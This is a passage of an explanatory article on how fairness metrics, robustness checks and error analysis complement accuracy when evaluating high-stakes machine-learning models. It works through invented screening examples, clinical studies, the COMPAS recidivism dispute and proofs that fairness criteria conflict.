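# Fairness, robustness and error analysis as evaluation metrics for machine-learning models in high-stakes settings

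## Why is average accuracy not enough to judge a high-stakes model?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may have a disease, employers to sort job applications, banks to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Someone has to measure how good a model's predictions are before anyone relies on it, and most people use accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

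Accuracy averages a model's performance over everyone in the test and every kind of mistake. Three other kinds of evaluation break down that average. Fairness metrics compare the model's decisions and errors across groups of people, such as sexes or races. Robustness metrics compare its performance on data similar to its training data with its performance on data from elsewhere. Error analysis means looking for the kinds of cases where its mistakes are concentrated.

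All of this matters most in high-stakes settings, where errors do serious harm, fall on identifiable people and are hard to undo. A missed cancer or a wrongly refused benefit can change the course of a life. Under *Article 7* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may add uses to the list of high-risk AI. It must consider, among other things, how intense the harm could be, whether it could fall disproportionately on a particular group, whether people can reasonably opt out, and how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The list, in *Annex III*, includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage, policing, asylum and the courts.

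### From a person's data to a decision

A model makes predictions from *features*, the recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age, a blood-test value or the pixels of an X-ray. The *label* is the true answer it should predict, such as whether the patient has the disease. An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the *training data*, cases whose labels are already known. Because a model can fit these cases by learning their quirks, evaluators score it on separate *test data*. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays for a model that detects an enlarged heart: 178,684 for training, 22,263 for validation (checks during development) and 22,281 for testing. The test images are *original data* because they come from the same source as the training images. X-rays from another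 hospital, period or population would be *external data*.

Many models produce a *risk score*, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the outcome. Somebody then chooses a *threshold*, and the model flags everyone who scores at or above it. The choice is a judgement about the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often sets its threshold at 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds between 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) and 40% (up to three for every two). With a given model, a lower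 threshold catches more of the sick but also flags more of the healthy.

### The confusion matrix and its rates

When a model screens people for a disease, each person falls into one of four groups. A *true positive* is a sick person the model flags, and a *false negative* is a sick person it misses. A *false positive* is a healthy person it flags, and a *true negative* is a healthy person it does not flag. The *confusion matrix* is the table of these four counts.

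Take an invented example. A hospital tests a screening model on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, with these results:

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B | 120 | 80 | 30 | 770 |
| Both | 520 | 180 | 130 | 1,170 |

All the common rates are fractions of these counts.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B | Both |
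|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | sick people among everyone | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions among all decisions | 80% | 89% | 84.5% |
| True positive rate | flagged people among the sick | 80% | 60% | 74.3% |
| False negative rate | missed people among the sick | 20% | 40% | 25.7% |
| False positive rate | flagged people among the healthy | 20% | 3.75% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | sick people among the flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
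| Selection rate | flagged people among everyone | 50% | 15% | 32.5% |

Medical papers usually call the true positive rate *sensitivity* and one minus the false positive rate *specificity*, while computer scientists often call the true positive rate *recall* and the positive predictive value *precision*. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, but nobody knows who is sick at the time of the prediction. A patient with a positive result therefore needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are sick. In the example, that patient has an 80% chance of being sick whichever group they belong to.

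The accuracy row is the odd one. The model is right more often in group B, by nine percentage points, and yet it misses 40% of the sick there against 20% in group A. The explanation is that accuracy mixes two rates in proportions set by the base rate:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × specificity

For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.80. For group B it gives 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.9625 = 0.89. Four fifths of group B are healthy, and the model is very good at leaving healthy people in B alone, so its poor record on the sick barely counts. A rule that flagged nobody at all would be 80% accurate in group B. Suppose half of group B were sick, as in group A, and the model's true and false positive rates stayed as they are. Its accuracy there would be about 78%, below that of group A. (Evaluators call this figure, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity,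 *balanced accuracy*.)

Real models also show how little a reader learns about missed cases from accuracy alone. The review *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* reports that a diabetes model built by Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano had an accuracy of 84.97%, a specificity of 98.08% and a sensitivity of 11.62%. These figures imply that about 15% of the people in the test had diabetes, so flagging nobody would have given almost the same accuracy, about 84.8%. The heart model that Bissoto and colleagues tested was right on 87% of images but missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. ADNEX at its 10% threshold was right on only 79% of 894 women, but it caught 414 of the 434 malignant tumours. These models do different jobs on different patients, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

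Accuracy is a sensible summary only when a miss and a false alarm do equal harm and it doesn't matter who suffers them. Equal harm corresponds to a decision threshold of 0.5. The harms are rarely equal in medicine, where a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary operation.

### Judging the scores themselves

The confusion matrix depends on the threshold. Two further measures use the scores directly, before anyone sets a threshold, so neither can be calculated from the example above, which gives only decisions.

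AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not depend on the base rate in the way accuracy does, but it also does not reflect how high or low the scores are. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. AUROC also does not give the error rates at the threshold a hospital uses. Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, because doctors act at a single threshold.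 The heart model, for example, has an AUROC of about 0.85 but a sensitivity of 0.47 at a threshold of 0.5.

A model has good *calibration* if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the people it scores at 0.3 turn out to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, as ADNEX was in an external test. Its developers built it on 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the test used women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Its AUROC on the new patients was high, at 0.91, but 434 tumours were malignant, 23% more than the roughly 353 its probabilities implied.

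Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities. Sensitivity improved, as did every measure on which only the correct probabilities can score best, but accuracy got worse. The old probabilities had been too low, so the correction pushed more women over the 10% threshold, most of them without cancer. Accuracy fell because it counts an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer as equal errors. Doctors who chose between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the one with the wrong probabilities. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for people with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs the benefit of true positives against the harm of false ones.

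### Three questions about the same model

Better summary measures help, but each still describes everyone with a single number. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to consider false positive and false negative rates, demonstrate that accuracy holds beyond the training conditions, and consider reporting results separately for different segments of the data. These recommendations relate to all three questions about the invented screening model.

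The model's errors fall unequally on the two groups. Sick people are twice as likely to go undetected in group B as in group A, while healthy people are more than five times as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Whether the model counts as fair therefore depends on which of these rates should be equal, and the formal fairness criteria differ on this. Equal accuracy in the two groups would not show that the model is fair, because different errors can produce the same accuracy. For example, a model that missed 200 sick people in group A and raised no false alarms would also be 80% accurate there. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to police facial recognition, where error rates can be unequal even when overall accuracy is equal.

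The 2,000 people came from one hospital, so the table doesn't show whether the model would perform as well at another. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues describe models for detecting COVID-19 in chest images that relied on traces of how and where staff had taken the images instead of on signs of disease. Such a model can score well on the original data and fail in a new hospital.

The four counts don't show whether the errors cluster. The 80 sick people whom the model missed in group B may have nothing in common, or most of them may be elderly, at an early stage of the disease, or patients of one clinic with an old scanner. Bissoto and colleagues looked for such clusters by having an algorithm sort their test X-rays into 15 subgroups of similar images. In one subgroup, associated with men of high body weight, accuracy was 0.89, slightly better than the 0.87 for the whole test, but sensitivity was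 only 0.10. That estimate has a margin of 0.10 either way, but even its upper end is less than half the overall sensitivity of 0.47. Comparing men with women would have revealed almost nothing, since sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.46 for women.

The questions overlap. A *slice* is any subset of the data whose members share a describable feature, such as group B, patients with pacemakers, or images from one type of scanner. A fairness evaluation is in that sense an error analysis whose slices somebody chose in advance, for moral or legal reasons. *Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting a metric separately for each group.

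Fairness and robustness meet when the mix of groups changes. Any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use is a *distribution shift*, and a new mix of otherwise unchanged groups is one of the simplest. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the formula for two groups. If π is the share of people who belong to group B, then

overall error = (1 − π) × error in A + π × error in B

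The model's error rate is 20% in group A and 11% in group B, so its error rate on the half-and-half test is 15.5%. If the hospital uses the model in a district where 80% of patients belong to group B, overall error falls to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 11% = 12.8%, and accuracy rises from 84.5% to 87.2%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) explains that such a change depends on how far the mix of groups shifts, how much their error rates differ, and whether the shift is towards the group with more errors. Here group B's share grows by 30 percentage points and its error rate is 9 points lower than group A's, so accuracy rises by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points.

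The model misses a larger share of sick patients in the new district. Out of every 1,000 patients there, 100 in group A and 160 in group B are sick, and the model misses 20 in group A and 64 in group B. That is 84 out of 260, or 32%, up from 26%, even though the model and its error rates within each group are the same. Because an overall figure is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups, *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting the result for the worst-served group alongside it. Which group that is depends on the measure. In this example it is A by accuracy and B by missed cases. The 32% figure also assumes that the error rates within each group stay the same. A new scanner or a milder form of the disease could change them, and the hospital would then have to test the model again on its own patients.

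## Which metrics measure fairness between groups?

Group fairness means that some statistic of a model's decisions or errors is equal, or nearly equal, across groups such as sexes or races. Many statistics can be compared this way. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness metrics for medical prediction alone. Most are variations on a few ideas, which the invented screening model can illustrate.

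Deleting group membership from the data doesn't reliably stop a model from using it, because other features together often reveal it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Deletion can even widen a gap between groups. Matos and colleagues describe a study of models that predict which glaucoma patients will need surgery. The gap in selection rates between the sexes was 0.134 for a model without the sensitive attributes and 0.038 for one with them. Evaluators therefore need to know each person's group and measure the outcomes for each group.

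The main metrics belong to three families, which differ in the people they compare:

- *Independence*: the decision or score is independent of group. Everyone counts, whatever their true outcome.
- *Separation*: the decision or score is independent of group among people with the same true outcome, for example among the sick.
- *Sufficiency*: the true outcome is independent of group among people with the same decision or score, for example among the flagged.

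In the table, P(flagged | sick) means the probability that the model flags a person, given that the person is sick.

| Family | Metric | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Demographic parity | P(flagged) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 150/1,000 = 15% |
| Separation | Equal opportunity | P(flagged \| sick) | 400/500 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Separation | Equalised odds | P(flagged \| sick) and P(flagged \| healthy) | 80% and 100/500 = 20% | 60% and 30/800 = 3.75% |
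| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | P(sick \| flagged) | 400/500 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |

The same model passes one test perfectly and fails the other three by wide margins. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* advises evaluators to start from the social goal and then find the statistic that matches it. That means asking what harm each metric would detect.

### Equal selection rates

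Demographic parity concerns exclusion, where one group rarely gets the job, the loan or the appointment. The selection rates in the example differ by 35 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 15/50 = 0.30. (The impact ratio is also the figure behind the four-fifths rule in US employment law.)

Equal selection rates are a poor standard for disease screening. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are sick, so a model that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.40. To reach a selection rate of 50% in group B, the hospital would have to flag 500 people there, at least 300 of them healthy. Hardt and colleagues add that an employer could hire the same share of applicants from two groups while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. This can happen without ill will if the employer has little data on one of the groups.

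Comparing selection rates between groups makes more sense when the labels can't be trusted. Suppose a hiring model learns from managers' past ratings, and the managers were prejudiced. Error rates would measure only how closely the model's predictions match those ratings, whereas selection rates don't depend on the ratings. Matos and colleagues give a medical example that Obermeyer and colleagues exposed in 2019. A US model used patients' past health-care costs as the label for their health needs. Black patients had had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. The model performed well overall, which hid the problem until after hospitals had begun using the model. Matos and colleagues think a metric that ignores the labels might have revealed the problem earlier.

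A refinement called conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates only among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as their qualifications or coexisting illnesses. Matos and colleagues recommend it under certain conditions and note that it fits EU non-discrimination law. The result depends heavily on who decides which characteristics are legitimate. An employer who demands an unnecessary degree could compare only applicants with that degree and find no discrimination.

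### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds as alternatives that a perfect model would always satisfy. Equal opportunity requires that people who qualify for a benefit have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan. In screening, where a flag leads to treatment, it means that sick people have the same chance of being flagged, which they don't in the example. The metric also suits hiring if the employer has a trustworthy record of who does the job well.

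When a flag leads to a burden, the false positive rate matters more. If the invented table described detention before trial, with "sick" replaced by "would reoffend", the court would detain 20% of the people in group A who would not reoffend and 3.75% of those in group B. Requiring only equal false positive rates is called *predictive equality*. Equalised odds is stricter because it requires equal true positive rates as well, and it fits decisions in which a miss and a false alarm both seriously harm the person concerned.

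Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives a lender a practical reason to collect better data on the group it knows least about, because the lender can't let the errors fall on that group. Matos and colleagues nevertheless advise against using equalised odds as a single score for medical models, because there is no settled way to combine a 20-point gap in one rate with a 16-point gap in the other. They would report the rates side by side.

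### Equal meaning of a flag or a score

Predictive parity matters most to whoever acts on the model's flags. If flags are less reliable in one group, more of its members undergo an unnecessary biopsy or police search for each real case found. The screening model's flags are equally reliable in both groups. But predictive parity doesn't cover the people the model leaves unflagged. Among them, 100 out of 500 are sick in group A (20%) and 80 out of 850 in group B (9.4%), so a negative result is less reliable in group A. Matos and colleagues advise reporting the reliability of both positive and negative results.

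Many doctors see a risk score instead of a flag, and for them the relevant metric is *calibration within groups*. In every group, people with a score of s should have the outcome with frequency s:

P(sick | score = s, group) = s

Checking this requires the scores. Here is one set that produces exactly the decisions in the example when the threshold is 0.5:

| Score | Group A: people (of whom sick) | Group B: people (of whom sick) |
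|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 (400) | 150 (120) |
| 0.20 | 500 (100) | 250 (50) |
| 0.05 | 0 | 600 (30) |

Calibration is perfect in both groups. A doctor who reads "20%" can take it at face value for any patient, and nobody gets too much or too little treatment because the score is systematically wrong for their group. Yet this is the same model that misses twice as large a share of the sick in group B. More of the sick people there have low scores, and the scores are honest about how uncertain those cases are. (When and why such conflicts are unavoidable is the subject of the next section.)

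A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If the hospital gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2, calibration within groups would still be perfect, but the scores would not distinguish between patients in the same group. Matos and colleagues therefore want calibration reported together with a measure of ranking. They also want a plot for each group, because some one-number summaries treat overestimates and underestimates alike.

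### Equal ranking

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, calculated separately in each group. For the scores above, counting ties as half, it is 0.80 in group A and 0.85 in group B. A gap means that the scores rank one group's patients less well. This comparison is useful during development, before anyone has chosen a threshold.

It is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Group B has the higher AUROC and also the higher share of missed cases. Even equal AUROCs can conceal very different errors. Take a blood test with three possible results that works equally well in two new groups, one with a base rate of 50% and one with a base rate of 20%:

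| Test result | Share of the sick | Share of the healthy | Calibrated score at a 50% base rate | Calibrated score at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.04 |

AUROC is 0.825 in both groups, because it depends only on how sick and healthy people are distributed across the three results. At a threshold of 0.3, the model flags people with high and middle results in the group with the 50% base rate, which gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%. In the other group it flags only people with high results, and the rates are 60% and 10%. The rates differ, even though nothing is wrong with the test or the calibration, because a middle result means a 50% risk in the first group and a 20% risk in the second, and the threshold lies between them.

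### Choices behind each figure

Evaluators who agree on a metric can still publish very different numbers, depending on how they compare the groups. Suppose a model detects 98% of the sick people in one group and 96% in another. The true positive rates differ by two percentage points, and their ratio is 0.98, so the groups look nearly equal. But the model misses 2% of the sick people in the first group and 4% in the second, so the ratio of false negative rates is 2. That ratio is more informative when misses are rare and deadly, though it can vary widely by chance when there are few cases.

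With more than two groups, evaluators must also choose which groups to compare. For a dementia model, *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (2026) divides each group's true positive rate by that of a reference group (women, white patients or people over 65). This can understate the spread, because two groups with ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 each differ from the reference by 0.1 but from each other by 0.2. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) instead uses the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This gap can never be negative, so chance alone will usually produce one, especially when groups are small. One racial category in that study contained 49 patients. If a model's true accuracy were 80%, an estimate from 49 patients would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

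Another weakness of the largest gap is that a hospital can shrink it by serving the best-off group worse, which is called *levelling down*. Reporting the result for the worst-served group avoids rewarding this, although that result can also reflect one small, unlucky sample. Matos and colleagues would set a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing parity. They point out that AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have quite different clinical consequences from AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, even though the gap is the same.

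The threshold may be the most consequential choice. If it drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in the screening example, the same model, with the same scores, flags everyone in group A and 400 people in group B, 170 of them sick. The gap in true positive rates narrows from 20 percentage points to 15 (100% in group A and 85% in group B), but the gap in false positive rates grows from 16 points to 71. Predictive parity no longer holds, since 50% of flagged people are sick in group A and 42.5% in group B. A fairness figure therefore has little value if it is calculated at a threshold nobody uses, yet Matos and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care models that used 0.5 purely for demonstration.

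### Net benefit

None of these metrics takes account of how bad each error is. *Net benefit* does, by using the threshold as a statement about costs. At the 10% threshold common for ovarian tumours, for example, a false alarm costs one ninth of what a true positive is worth. At a threshold t the exchange rate is t/(1 − t), and with N people in total

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

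At a threshold of 0.1, net benefit is 0.500 − 0.500/9 = 0.444 in group A and 0.170 − 0.230/9 = 0.144 in group B. For every 1,000 people, the decisions are worth as much as catching 444 sick people with no false alarms in group A, and 144 in group B. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* recommends plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve.

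The higher net benefit in group A doesn't show that the model favours that group, because net benefit can't exceed the base rate, which is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. The hospital could have matched the model's result in group A by flagging everyone. The model is useful only in group B, where it does better than the 0.111 net benefit of flagging everyone.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace the problem to the derivation. They start from a separate value for each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The usual formula then drops a term that depends on the base rate, which is harmless when comparing two models on the same people but not when comparing groups. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero everywhere, although it does more damage where the disease is common.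 Their *subgroup net benefit* puts the term back:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). A group with no disease has a value of 1, and a group in which everyone is sick and untreated has a value of 0. If the treatment in the example is half effective, the model raises group A's value from 0.50 to 0.72 and group B's from 0.80 to 0.87. Group A is still worse off, but the gap halves from 0.30 to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5 and a complete cure, the formula reduces to accuracy.

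Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with a model that refers people at risk of diabetes to a lifestyle programme. With no referrals, the value per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants, who develop diabetes more often. A model that used ethnicity as a feature raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group, whose value was 32 lower than under the model that included it. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only because needless referrals hurt both groups, so a smaller gap does not always mean a better outcome.

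These figures are based on a treatment effect of 0.58 for everybody, taken from one prevention programme. Such assumptions matter. According to *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026), a single net benefit is a sound measure of the whole population's welfare only if a true positive is worth the same, relative to a false negative, in every subgroup.

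*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) estimated the consequences for patients of revising UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers had removed race from the model and added earlier infections and length of fever. True positive rates for Black and other children became significantly more equal, but the gap in expected outcomes, valued mainly by the costs of care, did not change significantly (p = 0.44). That gap did fall from 0.015 to 0.007, and the comparison of recommendations covered only 292 children, so the result does not prove that there was no improvement. It does show that more equal error rates need not bring a measurable gain for patients.

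### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group metrics compare averages, so they can be satisfied while two nearly identical people receive opposite decisions. Under *individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, similar people must have similar chances of each decision. This requires a measure of similarity, which Hardt and colleagues note can be hard to find. For example, it is unclear whether two job applicants are alike if they have the same grades but went to very different schools. Under *counterfactual fairness*, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Testing this takes more than changing the entry for sex or race in the record and running the model again, because a different sex or race might also have changed the person's schooling, income or medical history. The evaluator needs a theory of what causes what,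 which can't be derived from the data alone. Group metrics require only decisions, groups and usually outcomes, which helps to explain why 61 of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found are group metrics. They left out counterfactual fairness because it requires predictions about hypothetical cases.

### What researchers propose and what they report

The review by Matos and colleagues covers literature from 2014 to 2024 and identifies 63 metrics from 42 studies. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. Forty-eight compare performance against recorded outcomes, so any prejudice in those labels affects them, and 33 depend on a threshold. Just one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility. The preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), listed 62 metrics from 41 studies, with 18 designed for health care. The journal version added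 a measure of ranking, but the numbers of threshold-dependent and utility metrics are the same in both. These counts of proposed metrics don't show how often each one is used.

Other reviews suggest that most medical studies use no fairness metrics. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined 45 prominent papers on heart disease and COVID-19 and found no fairness metric in any of them. Their search dates from November 2023, but more recent reviews of other fields also found little attention to fairness. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), 8 of 121 studies reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias, and 105 did not mention equity at all. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) found that 16.2% of studies on antimicrobial resistance compared subgroups,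 while all of them reported accuracy or a measure of ranking.

Researchers who examine fairness often leave out information readers need to interpret the results. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) covers 87 records, all of which identify the groups analysed. Only 36% reported the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it, and 44% reported the uncertainty of their subgroup results. 22% examined combined groups such as older Black women, whom separate comparisons by age, race and sex can miss.

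## Why can the fairness metrics not all be satisfied at once?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores and compared them with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending:

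| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black people nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at roughly the same rate, so the tool met predictive parity. ProPublica answered that this was the viewpoint of the judges who used the scores, and that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

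*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not resolve the dispute. Both sides had described the same tool correctly, and their findings are mathematically related.

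### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the connection from the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. The model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

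N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in their base rates must produce a difference in FPR. In Broward County, p/(1 − p) is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants.

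The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 52% of the white defendants who did, which raised the ratio. Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which lowered it. So the base rates make some imbalance unavoidable, but they don't determine the exact figures ProPublica found. Some critics thought only scores of 8 or more should count as a flag. Chouldechova found that the error rates remained unequal at that threshold, and by ProPublica's count Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to get a false alarm.

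The same identity holds for the invented screening model. It gives a false positive rate of 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0375 in group B, which match the rates in the original table.

Now suppose the hospital gives group B the same error rates as group A. Of the 200 sick people in B, the model flags 80%, or 160. Of the 800 healthy people, it flags 20%, which is also 160. Half of the flags in B are now wrong, so the positive predictive value in B has fallen from 80% to 50%, while in A it is still 80%. The hospital could instead require the model to catch 80% of the sick people and have a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups. Under the identity, the false positive rate in B must then be 5%, a quarter of the rate in A.

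Equal error rates and equal positive predictive value do not conflict when a model raises no false alarms, though few screening models come close to this. A model that detected 60% of the sick people in each group and never flagged a healthy person would have equal error rates and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups.

### The same conflict for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores, which need no threshold. They considered three conditions:

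- calibration within groups
- the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome
- the same average score in both groups among people who don't

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than two straight lines. Calibrated scores match how often the outcome occurs, so a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of the sick and x the average score of the healthy. Then

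p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

For group A, with a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to y = 1 − x. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it simplifies to y = 1 − 4x. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations must hold at once, which happens only when x = 0 and y = 1. Every healthy person then scores 0 and every sick person scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

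The scores in the previous section are calibrated, but they average higher in group A than in group B among both sick people (0.68 versus 0.54) and healthy people (0.32 versus 0.12).

Even when groups have equal base rates, the only solution that Kleinberg and colleagues can guarantee is to give everybody the same score, which meets all three conditions but is useless. A more informative solution may or may not exist. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of doctors who estimate each patient's risk by judgement.

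### Any two of the three families

Independence, separation and sufficiency conflict in pairs as well. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof for groups with different base rates. It starts from the fact that each group is a mixture of people with and without the outcome. For a yes/no flag this means

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

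Take independence and separation first. Under separation the two error rates are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Independence requires the left side to be zero. Since the base rates differ, the true and false positive rates must then be equal, so the model flags the sick and the healthy equally often and its flags give no information about who is sick.

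*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants from an older group, a third of whom repay on time, and a younger group, a tenth of whom do. The bank can satisfy both demographic parity (also called statistical parity) and equalized odds by preselecting 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, but this is no better than choosing at random. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity, because it would preselect 40% of the older group and 26% of the younger. Bargh and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare base rates before they rely on demographic parity.

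When two groups have different base rates, no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency, even a useless one. Sufficiency means that a given score implies the same probability of being sick in both groups. If we replace each score with that probability, the average in each group equals the group's base rate. Independence means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the two averages must be equal, which contradicts the different base rates.

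This argument requires full sufficiency. Predictive parity alone can coexist with demographic parity. For example, the hospital could flag 100 of the 1,000 people in each group, with 80 of those 100 sick in each case. The inequality would then be among the 900 people it didn't flag in each group, of whom 420 would be sick in group A and 120 in group B.

When a disease is more common in one group than another, only a perfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. If the score is a predicted probability of disease, sufficiency means that it is accurate in every group, so each group's average score equals its disease rate. Separation means that sick people have the same average score in every group, and so do healthy people. With different disease rates, both conditions can hold only if every sick person scores 1 and every healthy person scores 0.

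Conflicts like these are older than machine learning. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and found that the definitions could not all be satisfied at once.

### No finite checklist certifies fairness

The main result of Matsui Smola and Smola is of a different kind. They ask whether a model that passes every test on a list must be fair, and prove that no finite list is enough if the two groups' data differ. (They name the theorem after the game whose players try to catch every creature.)

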